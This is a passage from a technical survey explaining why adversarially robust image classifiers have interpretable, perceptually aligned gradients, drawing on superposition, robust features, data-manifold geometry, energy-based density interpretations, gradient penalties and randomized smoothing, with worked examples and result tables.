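A rival account places the fragility in how a network stores features rather than in the features themselves. A layer with 500 neurons might need to represent thousands of things, such as fur, wheels and feathers. It can do so by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations, even though there is no room for all of the directions to be perpendicular. This arrangement is called superposition. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, with each direction of length one, then reading off feature $j$ gives

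$$a_j + \sum_{i\ne j} a_i\,\langle v_i, v_j\rangle$$

The sum, which is interference from the other features, is usually small because an ordinary image activates only a few of them, but an attacker can activate many at once. If 100 unrelated features each overlap with "fur" by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.05 makes "fur" appear to rise by 0.5.

Nelson Elhage and colleagues described the link between superposition and adversarial examples in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), but were reluctant to say how much it matters in real networks. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition may be the main cause. This would explain why perturbations look like noise, since they mix faint traces of many unrelated features. It would also explain the results from the mislabelled images, because those traces come from features useful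 for classifying. If adversarial training reduces the overlap between features, an attacker has to add visible fur to an image to activate the "fur" feature, which would make both the neurons and the gradients easier to read.

Gorton and Lewis tested this in small networks that compress 100 artificial features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. When the features were rarer, the networks stored more of them and were generally more vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced the number of features stored. One standard network had about twice as much average interference as its robust counterpart.

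Their evidence from a real network, ResNet-18, is indirect. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of features at a time, and found that robust networks' activations were easier to rebuild. They interpret this as a sign of less superposition and say they can't think of another cause. Another possible cause is that a robust network's activations vary in fewer independent ways.

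Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, found that fewer such dimensions can increase interference. They passed image classifiers' representations through a narrow layer and tested whether the overlap between classes predicted an attack's effect on the logits of classes other than the original and the target. The correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and 0.16 with ten dimensions. In networks without a narrow layer, strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised the correlation to 0.79. On artificial data, attacks transferred between networks 98% of the time when the training data forced their features into the same arrangement, and 5% of the time when it didn't.

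Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't always the cause. In their account, the same pattern in an image can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features overlap with it. This account fits the failure of the robustified images better than a fixed division of the data does. They leave open how adversarial training rearranges the features, so the link from superposition to readable gradients is still a conjecture.

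### From robust features to the direction of the gradient

Even if a network uses only robust features, it takes a further argument to show that its gradient will look right. Ilyas and colleagues supplied one for a simple case in which both classes are Gaussian clouds of points with the same covariance $\Sigma$, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$. The most accurate classifier predicts the sign of $x^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, so its gradient points along $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Adversarial training with a small enough ℓ2 limit learns the same centres but replaces the covariance with

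$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac12\Sigma + \tfrac1\lambda I + \sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $1/\lambda$ is zero without an attack and grows with the limit.

Suppose an input has two values, with $\mu=(1,\,0.2)$ and standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. The second value is useful but fragile. Alone, it gives 98% accuracy, compared with 84% for the first, but a shift of only 0.4 reverses it, whereas reversing the first takes a shift of 2.

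| $1/\lambda$ | Direction of the gradient | Angle to the line between the classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | (1, 20) | 76° |
| 0.1 | (1, 1.74) | 49° |
| 1 | (1, 0.47) | 14° |

The standard gradient points almost entirely along the fragile value. As the attack gets stronger, the gradient turns towards the line joining the centres of the two classes, and following it makes a typical member of one class more like a typical member of the other.

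The general theorem is weaker than this example suggests. It guarantees that robust training reduces the worst angle over all possible positions of the centres, but with more than two dimensions the angle for a particular pair of classes need not improve. The line between the centres also poorly represents what people recognise. In photographs, it would be the difference between the average cat and the average dog, and both averages are blurs. The Gaussian model also leaves out the rapid ripples that a deep network's gradient can contain. Explanations based on off-manifold robustness, or resistance to changes that lead away from natural images, address the gradient more directly.

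### Robust patterns that people don't use

Even if robust networks share one invariance with human vision, as Tsipras and colleagues conjectured, they need not share the others. Adversarial training removes patterns that are too faint for people to use, but people may not use all the remaining ones either. The network may also learn to ignore changes that people consider important.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) demonstrated both problems on MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They looked for the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example, a small change that alters what people see in the picture but not the network's classification. Their program took a digit, searched the training set for the image of a different digit that best matched it after small shifts and rotations, and altered the original to look more like that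 image, within an ℓ∞ limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand under the same kind of limit. Forty people then labelled the results.

At a limit of 0.4, at least 70% of people agreed on a new label for 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the handmade ones. At 0.3, the limit Tsipras and colleagues used for the MNIST networks with readable gradients, the automated figure was 21%. On the automated examples at 0.3 that had changed people's answers, a standard network agreed with people 33% of the time and a network adversarially trained at that limit 0% of the time. These samples are small, but Tramèr and colleagues also found that agreement fell steadily as they trained networks at larger limits.

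One network came with a proof that it would keep the correct label for at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. It kept the original label on 96% of the automated examples, but it agreed with people's new labels on only 63% of them and on only 12% of the handmade examples. The proof is correct, but it relies on the false assumption that a change of 0.4 never alters what the digit is.

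Tramèr and colleagues say that if a network ignores the difference between a 3 and a 5 but still does well on the test set, it must use "overly robust" features, which predict the label in the dataset and survive attack but don't define the class for people. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8, and small perturbations can't change it much. The researchers adapted the toy distribution to show how relying on such features can go wrong. One number, of size 0.5, defines the true class, and another, of size 1, happens to agree with it in a tidied-up dataset. An attack of size 0.99 can reverse the first but not the second, so the most robust classifier ignores the number that defines the class and relies on the other one.

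Below 0.5, both numbers remain predictive, and adversarial training does not favour the right one. This is probably the more common situation with photographs, where training limits are much smaller relative to the object. For example, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple in one ImageNet photograph took an ℓ2 change of 19, while many robust ImageNet networks are trained with a limit of 3. The horse–zebra classifier that associated horses with blue sky used a robust pattern of this kind, so its gradients could be smooth and easy to recognise but still show the sky.

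Extra training can supply some of the missing invariances. When Tramèr and colleagues also rotated and shifted the digits during adversarial training, the networks agreed with people more often, though those trained at large limits still did worse than a standard network. A better measure of distance than the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm would also help, but one that always ranked images of the same class as closer than images of different classes would already solve the classification problem, since anyone could then give a picture the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

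## Explanations from the geometry and density of the data

Two explanations start with where natural images lie in pixel space, whereas the robust-features explanation starts with the patterns a network uses. The geometric explanation is that natural images fill only a thin part of pixel space, and adversarial training makes a network ignore changes that lead out of it. The density explanation is that a classifier's logits can be read as an estimate of how probable each image is, and that adversarial training improves this estimate. Either would explain why following a robust network's gradient leads from one plausible image to another.

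### Directions along the data and away from it

Take images of two pixels, and suppose that the second pixel is always zero. All the data then lie on the horizontal axis, with the positive class to the right of zero and the negative class to the left. Two linear classifiers, which both predict the class from the sign of a weighted total, compare as follows at the image (1, 0):

| | Weights (1, 5) | Weights (1, 0) |
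|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the data | 100% | 100% |
| Total for the image | 1 | 1 |
| Shortest change that reaches the boundary | (−0.04, −0.19) | (−1, 0) |
| Length of that change | 0.20 | 1 |
| Share of the gradient's squared length that points off the axis | 96% | 0% |

Both classifiers label all the data correctly, because the second weight always multiplies zero. But an attacker can change the second pixel, and the first classifier responds to it five times as strongly as to the first pixel. Standard training leaves the second weight at its random initial value, because the loss doesn't depend on it. An attacker with an ℓ2 limit of ε can shift the total by ε times the length of the weight vector, so shrinking the second weight lowers the worst-case loss without reducing accuracy.

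Real images vary at least slightly in every direction, so the contrast is less sharp. Kim and colleagues conjectured that a standard network's decision boundary tilts along directions where the data vary little, and that adversarial training removes the tilt. They checked this with small ReLU networks that separated two Gaussian clouds in a plane. The standard network's boundary was tilted, and its adversarial examples lay outside both clouds. Adversarial training reduced the tilt, and training with a stronger attack reduced it more. Perturbations then moved points from one cloud towards the other. The conjecture also fits their finding that robust networks' adversarial examples stay closer to the data manifold, but Kim and colleagues left a proper test of it to later work.

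The second pixel here carries no information about the class, whereas the fragile value in the Gaussian example from the theory of robust features helped to predict it.

### Off-manifold robustness

If the data manifold curves, the directions that run along it change from place to place. At each image $x$, a flat plane touches the manifold, and this tangent plane contains the directions that stay on the manifold for a short distance. On the surface of the Earth, north and east are tangent directions, and up is orthogonal to both. Let $P_x$ be the matrix that projects any vector onto the tangent plane at $x$. Srinivas and colleagues use it to define two properties of a network output $f$. With $u$ for random noise, the output is $\rho_1$-off-manifold robust if

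$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}\le\rho_1,\qquad u_{\text{off}}=(I-P_x)\,u$$

and its gradients are $\rho_2$-aligned with the manifold if

$$\frac{\|\nabla_x f(x)-P_x\nabla_x f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla_x f(x)\|^2}\le\rho_2$$

The first ratio compares the response to the orthogonal part of the noise with the response to all of the noise. The second is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies outside the tangent plane.

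Srinivas and colleagues proved that for Gaussian noise the two ratios become equal as the standard deviation σ approaches zero. Tiny noise $u$ changes the output by the inner product of $u$ and the gradient, and the square of this change averages $\sigma^2\|\nabla_x f\|^2$. If the noise has only its orthogonal part, the average includes only the orthogonal part of the gradient, and σ² cancels when this average is divided by the first. For the two-pixel classifiers, both ratios are 25/26 with weights (1, 5) and zero with weights (1, 0).

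The theorem restates a question about how gradients look as one about which changes a network ignores, but it doesn't explain why training would make a network ignore those changes. Both properties are relative, since multiplying $f$ by 1,000 changes neither ratio. With larger noise, the equality depends on how sharply the manifold curves.

### Signal and distractor

A gradient can lie in the tangent plane without highlighting the object, because changing the background, such as replacing the grass behind a dog with sand, also turns one natural image into another. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide each image into a signal and a distractor. The distractor is the largest set of pixels whose distribution is the same for every class, and the signal is the rest. If dogs and cats appear equally often in front of every background, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor.

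Their second theorem concerns the Bayes-optimal classifier, the most accurate one that anyone could build with perfect knowledge of how the images of each class are distributed. If all classes are equally common, the gradient of its log-probability for class $i$ is

$$\nabla_x\log p(i\mid x)=\nabla_x\log p(x\mid i)-\sum_j p(j\mid x)\,\nabla_x\log p(x\mid j)$$

Suppose an image has three pixels, the third of which shows the background. The gradient of the log-density is (2, −1, 4) for dogs and (−1, 1, 4) for cats, and the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 80%. The average of the two gradients, weighted by the class probabilities, is (1.4, −0.6, 4). Subtracting this from the dog gradient gives the classifier's gradient for "dog", (0.6, −0.4, 0). The third component is zero because the background contributes the same amount for both classes. More generally, by the theorem, the gradient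 of a Bayes-optimal classifier lies on the signal manifold, which excludes the distractor.

The definition of a distractor is too weak to guarantee the cancellation. Suppose an image has two pixels that are equally bright in one class and differ in the other, and each pixel alone has the same distribution in both classes. Either pixel can then count as a distractor, yet the best classifier needs both. The theorem holds if the distractor adds no information about the class once the signal is known, as with an unrelated background.

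Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that many datasets can't be usefully divided this way. In MNIST the whole digit matters, and in datasets with many varied classes, the backgrounds usually differ between classes too. The whole image is then signal, so even a perfect classifier's gradient may not single out the object.

The rest of their argument relies on the hypotheses that gradients are perceptually aligned exactly when they lie on the signal manifold, and that robust networks have such gradients.

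### An even-handed penalty with an uneven effect

The second hypothesis is surprising because methods for making networks robust treat all directions alike. An attacker with an ℓ2 limit may move as far off the manifold as along it. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the unevenness comes from the rest of the training objective. A penalty on the gradient's size splits into two parts, because the tangent and orthogonal parts of the gradient are perpendicular:

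$$\lambda\|\nabla_x f\|^2=\lambda\|\nabla_x^{\text{on}} f\|^2+\lambda\|\nabla_x^{\text{off}} f\|^2$$

A network has to respond to some changes along the manifold to tell classes apart, so lowering the first part eventually raises the classification loss, while lowering the second part does not.

The two-pixel example shows this with one image of each class, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and a penalty of λ times the squared length of the weight vector added to the cross-entropy loss. The best weights are (2.8, 0) for λ = 0.01, (1.2, 0) for λ = 0.1 and (0.22, 0) for λ = 1. Even the weakest penalty removes the second weight, so stronger ones only shrink the first, which lowers the probability of the correct class from 94% to 76% and then to 56%.

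If the argument is right, making a network more robust should first reduce its off-manifold sensitivity with little effect on accuracy, which should fall once on-manifold sensitivity falls too. The argument isn't a proof, because the weights of a deep network affect both parts of the gradient at once. It also assumes that the data manifold and the signal manifold coincide.

### Measuring the two sensitivities

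To test the prediction, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a gradient penalty, a penalty on changes caused by random noise, randomized smoothing or ℓ2 adversarial training. They varied the strength of each method and repeated each run with ten random seeds. They took the tangent plane from an autoencoder that compressed each image into 128 numbers. They then projected random noise onto that plane or onto the directions orthogonal to it, and measured how far noise of a fixed length moved the network's output.

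They also compared the networks' gradients with an independent picture of the data, the score estimated by a diffusion model. If $D(x,\sigma)$ is the model's denoised version of an image with noise level σ, the score is

$$\nabla_x\log p(x,\sigma)=\frac{D(x,\sigma)-x}{\sigma^2}$$

so it is positive wherever the model would brighten the image. LPIPS, which compares two pictures by the activations they cause in AlexNet, measured how similar the gradient looked to the score. The researchers chose the noise levels that gave the clearest-looking scores before they made any comparison with gradients.

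The results were similar across the training methods and fell into three regimes:

| | Off-manifold sensitivity | On-manifold sensitivity | Accuracy | Gradient's similarity to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High, and above on-manifold sensitivity at first | Roughly constant | High | Low but rising |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Low | Roughly constant | Still fairly high | Highest |
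| Excessive robustness | Very low | Falling | Falling steeply | Falling |

On ImageNet images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, similarity to the score also rose and then fell. This pattern could explain why the skin-lesion maps in Margeloiu and colleagues' study became noisy again at large perturbation limits. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that benchmarks should stop rewarding robustness beyond that of the Bayes-optimal classifier, whose output has to change when the object itself changes.

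The sensitivity measurements are a more lenient test than the definition, because a network that responds somewhat less to off-manifold noise could still have gradients that point mostly off the manifold. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, so 2,944 directions lie outside the 128-dimensional tangent plane, and noise of a fixed length has only a small component in each of them. If a network responded equally to both kinds of noise, about 96% of its gradient's squared length would still lie off the manifold. For half of it to lie on the manifold, the network's response to off-manifold noise would have to be almost five times smaller than its response to on-manifold noise.

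Srinivas and colleagues admit that the score is also an imperfect reference, which they used because nobody has the Bayes-optimal classifier for photographs. The score for a class includes the background, which the optimal classifier's gradient should leave out, so a gradient that outlined the whole scene could match the score better than one that showed only the object. The MNIST experiment with an added letter "A" avoids this problem because the researchers knew which pixels were irrelevant. The robust network's lower sensitivity to noise on the letter supports the second hypothesis, though in a much simpler setting.

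They also admit that they lack a rigorous explanation for why robust training leads to off-manifold robustness. Later work sometimes treats this step as settled. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, for example, cites their account as the reason distances measured with a robust network should favour paths along the data manifold.

### When the data are too sparse to form a surface

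A few thousand points in a space of 3,072 dimensions may not trace any surface a network could learn. Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*. They call a dataset sparse, relative to a type of model, if a model of a certain simple form can change its loss on any one training example without affecting its loss on the others.

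In that simple form, which they call normal alignment, the gradient of each logit $k$ at a training image $x_i$ is a multiple of the image, $c_{ik}\,x_i$, where $c_{ik}$ is a number. Walker and colleagues proved that this form gives the lowest training loss on sparse data when the combined size of the gradients and biases at each image can't exceed a fixed limit. This is because a weight vector of a given length has the largest inner product with an image when it points in the same direction as the image. For the image (4, 3), a vector of length 1 has an inner product of 5 if it is (0.8, 0.6), 4 if it is (1, 0) and zero if it is (−0.6, 0.8).

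They also proved that the same arrangement puts the linear decision boundary as far from the image as possible, if the difference between the biases isn't too large relative to the difference between the gradients. This extends the link that Etmann and colleagues found between robustness and a gradient's resemblance to the image.

Standard training doesn't produce this alignment reliably. Any part of the gradient perpendicular to the image adds nothing to the logit at that image, so minimising the loss doesn't require removing it. Small random noise makes that part affect the output. Walker and colleagues penalise the resulting change, and as the noise shrinks, their penalty approaches the squared size of all the logits' gradients. This is essentially the gradient penalty that Srinivas and colleagues used, and the same reasoning explains why that penalty removes the second weight in the two-pixel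 example.

However, the two theories disagree about which direction should remain. If the data lie on a circle around the origin, the tangent at (1, 0) points up or down, while a normal-aligned gradient points outwards, off the manifold. The conflict is milder for photographs, because multiplying an image by 1.01 gives another natural image, so the direction of the image is roughly tangent to the manifold. But a multiple of the image includes its background, which a gradient on the signal manifold would omit if it were irrelevant.

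Experiments suggest that normal alignment matters most when data are scarce. In fully connected networks trained on part of MNIST, alignment fell as Walker and colleagues added altered copies of the training images. In networks trained robustly on CIFAR-10, alignment rose with network size. Walker and colleagues also used the idea of normal alignment to design a kernel classifier for tabular data. Compared with the ordinary version, the new classifier raised alignment from 0.31 to 0.38 and reduced the success rate of attacks from 71.6% to 68.3%, but it also lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 83.2%. These gains are small, and the theory covers only the gradients at training examples, so it can't yet explain readable gradients on new photographs.

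### A density hidden in the logits

The second account builds on the freedom to add the same number to all of an image's logits without changing its probabilities. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, gave this unused freedom a meaning. They read the logits as a joint density of images and labels:

$$p(x,y)=\frac{\exp(z_y(x))}{Z},\qquad p(x)=\frac{\sum_k\exp(z_k(x))}{Z}$$

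The constant $Z$ makes the total probability equal one. Nobody can compute it for a real network, but it cancels in comparisons between images. Dividing the first density by the second gives back the ordinary softmax, so this reading doesn't change the classifier's predictions. The corresponding energies are

$$E(x,y)=-z_y(x),\qquad E(x)=-\log\sum_k\exp(z_k(x))$$

and lower energy means higher density. The gradient of a logit is then the gradient of $\log p(x,y)$, which is the same as that of $\log p(x\mid y)$, the score for class $y$. If a network's implied density were accurate, its logit gradients would match the diffusion model's score, and following them would lead to plausible images of the class.

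We have no reason to expect a standard network to imply an accurate density, because its training loss depends only on the class probabilities. With two classes, logits of 8 and 2 give the same probabilities as logits of 1 and −5, although the implied density is about 1,100 times higher in the first case.

The cross-entropy loss is the difference between the two energies:

$$L(\theta,x,y)=E(x,y)-E(x)$$

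An attack can therefore raise the loss by raising $E(x,y)$, lowering $E(x)$ or both. Here are invented logits for a picture of a dog before and after two attacks:

| | Original | Attack that raises the loss for "dog" | Attack that lowers the loss for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits (dog, cat, truck) | 8, 2, 1 | 3, 15, 1 | −1, 6, −2 |
| $E(x,\text{dog})$ | −8 | −3 | 1 |
| $E(x)$ | −8.0 | −15.0 | −6.0 |
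| Loss for "dog" | 0.003 | 12.0 | 7.0 |
| Implied density relative to the original | 1 | about 1,100 | about 0.14 |

Real standard networks show the same contrast. Beadini and Masi reported in *Exploring the Connection between Robust and Generative Models* (2023) that stronger untargeted attacks, which only raise the loss of the correct label, greatly increase the density that a network implies for the image. Mirza, Briglia and colleagues confirmed this on CIFAR-10 in *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models* (2024), but found that targeted PGD lowered the density and that some other attacks hardly changed it. The description of adversarial examples as points of high energy in *Your Classifier Can Do More* therefore can't hold for $E(x)$ under every attack. Standard networks assign higher density to many images with noise-like perturbations than to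 real photographs, so their implied density is badly wrong.

### Adversarial training as density fitting

When an energy-based model learns from data, each update follows

$$\nabla_\theta\log p(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p}\big[\nabla_\theta E(x')\big]-\nabla_\theta E(x)$$

which lowers the energy of the real image $x$ and raises that of images $x'$ drawn from the model. Langevin sampling finds these images by starting from noise and taking many small steps down the energy gradient, with a little fresh noise at each step. This resembles PGD, since both change an image by following gradients, and the training then adjusts the weights in response to the result.

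*Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* points out, however, that an attack finds a point where $E(x,y)$ is high, and adversarial training then lowers the energy there. Energy-based training instead finds points of low energy and raises their energy. Both can leave a smooth region of low energy around the real images. In the standard network that the paper plots, the energy changes steeply around a real image and is lowest elsewhere, so following the gradient leads away from the data.

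The paper tracked both energies on CIFAR-10 over 50 epochs of adversarial training. Weight updates consistently lowered $E(x,y)$ for the adversarial examples, but their effect on $E(x)$ fluctuated around zero. Generated images looked better when the search followed $E(x,y)$ alone instead of the full loss. As the account predicts, a network trained with random noise instead of attacks could also generate recognisable images, but only if the noise was strong, because random noise is usually an inefficient way to find points of high energy.

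Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model*, made the comparison exact. To fit the joint density of a real image $x$ and its label $y$, training should raise the logit $z_y(x)$ and lower $z_{\hat y}(\hat x)$, where $\hat x$ and $\hat y$ are an image and label drawn from the model. Adding and subtracting $z_y(\hat x)$ splits the required weight update into two parts:

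$$\nabla_\theta\big[z_y(x)-z_{\hat y}(\hat x)\big]=\underbrace{\nabla_\theta\big[z_y(x)-z_y(\hat x)\big]}_{\text{consistency}}+\underbrace{\nabla_\theta\big[z_y(\hat x)-z_{\hat y}(\hat x)\big]}_{\text{contrast}}$$

Averaged over the predicted label $\hat y$, the contrast part is the gradient of $\log p(y\mid\hat x)$. This is exactly the adversarial training update when $\hat x$ is an adversarial example, and the standard update when $\hat x$ is a real image. On this view, standard networks generate poor images because they are never trained on anything beyond the data.

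Wang and colleagues call adversarial training a biased form of density fitting, and the bias is substantial. PGD searches near a real image for an input that causes a mistake, so adversarial examples aren't random samples from the model's density. More seriously, adversarial training leaves out the consistency part. The contrast part compares two logits of the same image, so adding the same function of the image to every logit doesn't change it. Only the consistency part compares the density at two different images. The adversarial loss therefore can't determine the implied density, however well the network fits the labels. If robust networks have better densities, the architecture and the way gradient descent moves the weights must also contribute.

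Existing networks provide some support. Mirza and colleagues compared $E(x)$ before and after attack in eight robust CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 49.25% to 70.69%. The gap between the two values was generally closer to zero in more robust networks. During adversarial training, the gap widened sharply when robust overfitting began and accuracy on attacked test images started to fall. *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models* (Mirza, Briglia and colleagues, 2025) found that penalising the gap reduced this overfitting.

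A small gap shows that the implied density is smooth near real images, but not that it is correct. A network that gave every image the same density would have no gap. The most robust of the eight networks also needed more steps than the least robust one to generate a meaningful image, perhaps because it was trained with a different loss.

Researchers have also deliberately trained classifiers to fit a density. *Generative Robust Classification* (Yin, 2022) used adversarial training to learn a separate density for each class. Its classifier performed about as well as an ordinary robust network against perturbations within the training limit, and much better against larger ones. *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses adversarial training in place of Langevin sampling, which had made earlier joint models unstable to train. Attacks can thus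 help to fit a density when that is part of the training objective, which it isn't in ordinary adversarial training.

### Where the two accounts agree and differ

The accounts are compatible because a network can have logits that depend strongly on a pixel and probabilities that don't depend on it. An off-manifold robust network is insensitive to changes that lead away from the data, while an accurate density falls steeply in those directions. Suppose that the second pixel in the two-pixel example varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both classes, instead of always being zero. The log-density then contains the term $-50x_2^2$. At (1, 0.1), its derivative for the second pixel is −10, which points back to the axis. The term is the same for both classes, so it cancels from the probabilities even when the logits contain it.

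Both accounts predict that a robust network's gradient on a real photograph follows directions in which natural images vary, and that training with random noise should help. The similarity between gradients and the diffusion score supports both accounts, but arguably supports the density account more directly, because Srinivas and colleagues used the gradients of logits rather than of probabilities.

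The manifold and density explanations lead to different predictions for images far from the data. If the gradient pointed only along the manifold, following it would leave noise in place, while following the gradient of an accurate density would remove it. When Mirza and colleagues generated images with a robust network, starting from random noise gave unrealistic results, with an FID of 357, compared with 65 when they started from a Gaussian fitted to each class. The implied density thus seems useful near the data and unreliable further away, as one would expect if training covers only a small neighbourhood of each image.

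The geometric account also predicts that gradients get worse when robustness becomes excessive, which the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet experiments confirmed. The density account makes no clear prediction about this, but it does predict that a network fitted to a density will resist attacks without adversarial training. Du and Mordatch found some evidence for this in *Implicit Generation and Generalization in Energy-Based Models* (2019). Their CIFAR-10 model was more robust than the network of Mądry and colleagues at ℓ∞ limits above 13 brightness steps, but it classified only 49.6% of unaltered images correctly. Yin and colleagues describe the robustness of earlier joint models as weak.

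Off-manifold robustness also doesn't stop a network from being confident about meaningless images. If the two-pixel classifier with weights (1, 0) gives the image (3, 0) a probability of 95%, it gives (3, 100) the same probability. To study this problem, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) defines a class's "perceptual manifold" as all the images that a network assigns to the class with more than 90% confidence, and relates the dimension of this set to robust accuracy. For the two-pixel classifier, the set is a half-plane, although the data lie on a line. The 90% threshold is well above the 60% to 70% confidence that robust networks typically have in CIFAR-10 test images they classify correctly, so many real images fall outside the set.

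Neither account replaces the explanation from robust features. When Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on mislabelled adversarial examples, it learned to classify ordinary photographs. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that vary among real photographs, and a purely off-manifold perturbation would contain no such patterns. The two views are easier to reconcile if "off-manifold" means outside the 128 directions of an autoencoder, since such a small model discards fine texture. A faint texture that helps predict the label would then be both a non-robust feature and an off-manifold direction.

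## Whether adversarial training is necessary, and whether readable gradients bring robustness

Most of the networks described so far became robust through adversarial training, so their properties could come from that method or from robustness itself. If robustness is the cause, other methods that make a network robust should also produce readable gradients and recognisable class features. Conversely, training a network to have readable gradients might make it robust.

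### Penalising the size of the gradient

In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Ross and Doshi-Velez obtained readable gradients without training on adversarial examples. They trained small networks on digits, letters and house numbers, using the same penalty on the input gradient that Etmann and colleagues later used. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun had proposed this penalty in 1992 to improve accuracy on new data. It slightly more than doubled the training time per batch, because each step computes the gradient over the pixels and then how to change the weights to shrink that gradient.

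The penalised networks' gradients looked smoother and made more sense than those of standard networks. Adversarial training helped only slightly, but Ross and Doshi-Velez trained on a mix of one-step attacks and unaltered images, which is much weaker than training against PGD.

They also ran a small test with 11 people. Each person saw 30 pictures of digits that an attack had altered until a network read them as a chosen target digit. Without knowing the original digit, people gave the two answers they found most plausible. A mistake counted as reasonable if they named the target or couldn't recognise any digit:

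| | Standard network | Penalised network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST: target was people's first choice | 2.0% | 16.4% |
| MNIST: mistake was reasonable | 26.0% | 41.8% |
| House numbers: target was people's first choice | 40.0% | 46.3% |
| House numbers: mistake was reasonable | 63.3% | 81.5% |

The differences in reasonable mistakes had p-values of 0.07 and 0.08, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. The test didn't include adversarially trained networks, so it can't show which method gives more convincing changes.

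It is less clear that these networks were robust. They resisted adversarial examples made for other networks, but Ross and Doshi-Velez noted that they seemed vulnerable to attacks that used the networks' own gradients.

Better evidence came from Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. They trained a Swin Transformer, a modern image classifier, on unaltered ImageNet photographs to minimise

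$$0.8\,L + 1.2\,\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1$$

with ε = 4/255. This ℓ1 penalty approximates training against a one-step attack, but without creating any adversarial examples. Robust accuracy here is under AutoAttack with ℓ∞ limits:

| | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 1/255 | Robust accuracy, 4/255 | Correlation between loss gradient and edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | −0.44 |
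| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 51.58% | +0.57 |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 56.12% | +0.57 |

The last column compares the log of the gradient's magnitude at each pixel with the log of the edge strength there. The standard network's largest derivatives tended to be in flat areas of the photograph, while both robust networks' tended to be at edges. The penalty therefore reproduced this aspect of adversarial training almost exactly, and each batch took 63% as long as with adversarial training.

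Earlier gradient penalties had performed much worse on ImageNet, and a large part of the difference comes from the activation function. A penalised ResNet-50 with ReLU reached only 6.82% robust accuracy. Replacing ReLU with GELU, a similar function without the sharp corner at zero, raised this to 30.00%, close to the 32.64% that adversarial training achieved with GELU. A ReLU network's gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues argue that these jumps make gradient descent unreliable for minimising a gradient penalty.

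### Averaging over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing is a more distinct route to robustness because it changes how the finished classifier makes its predictions:

1. Train a network, called the base network, on images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ.
2. To classify a new image, make many copies of it, each with fresh noise of the same strength.
3. Run the base network on every copy and average the class probabilities.
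4. Predict the class with the highest average.

Moving the original image a short distance hardly changes the cloud of noisy copies around it, so the averages can't change much either. If the two highest averages are $p_1$ and $p_2$, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\big)$$

can change the prediction. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With σ = 0.5 and averages of 90% and 10%, the guaranteed distance is 0.64. Nobody can calculate the averages exactly for a neural network, so in practice the guarantee uses estimates from many samples and holds with high probability.

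Kaur and colleagues smoothed an ImageNet ResNet-50 in this way with σ = 0.5. They then changed photographs to raise a chosen class's logit, averaging the gradient over 20 noisy copies at each step and allowing a total ℓ2 change of up to 40. With σ = 1, the changes tended to form one coherent object, while with σ = 0.25 they formed parts of the object scattered across the picture. They also generated images from random seeds, as Santurkar and colleagues had done. The results were recognisable but often lacked overall structure. For example, a picture of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes.

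These comparisons were by eye, but they show that generating class features doesn't require adversarial training. Srinivas and colleagues later supported this with measurements, finding the same three regimes of robustness with a gradient penalty, random noise and adversarial training. But no experiment can show that every robust network has readable gradients. A tiny ripple in the loss could spoil a robust network's gradients without making the network much easier to fool.

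### Weak attacks are enough

If robustness produces readable gradients, how much of it does a network need? Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with four ℓ∞ limits and tested them with a ten-step PGD attack:

| Limit in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, 4/255 | Accuracy under attack, 8/255 |
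|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 90.88% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 90.95% | 34.33% | 4.53% |
| 2/255 | 90.88% | 50.76% | 14.41% |
| 4/255 | 89.79% | 61.28% | 27.30% |
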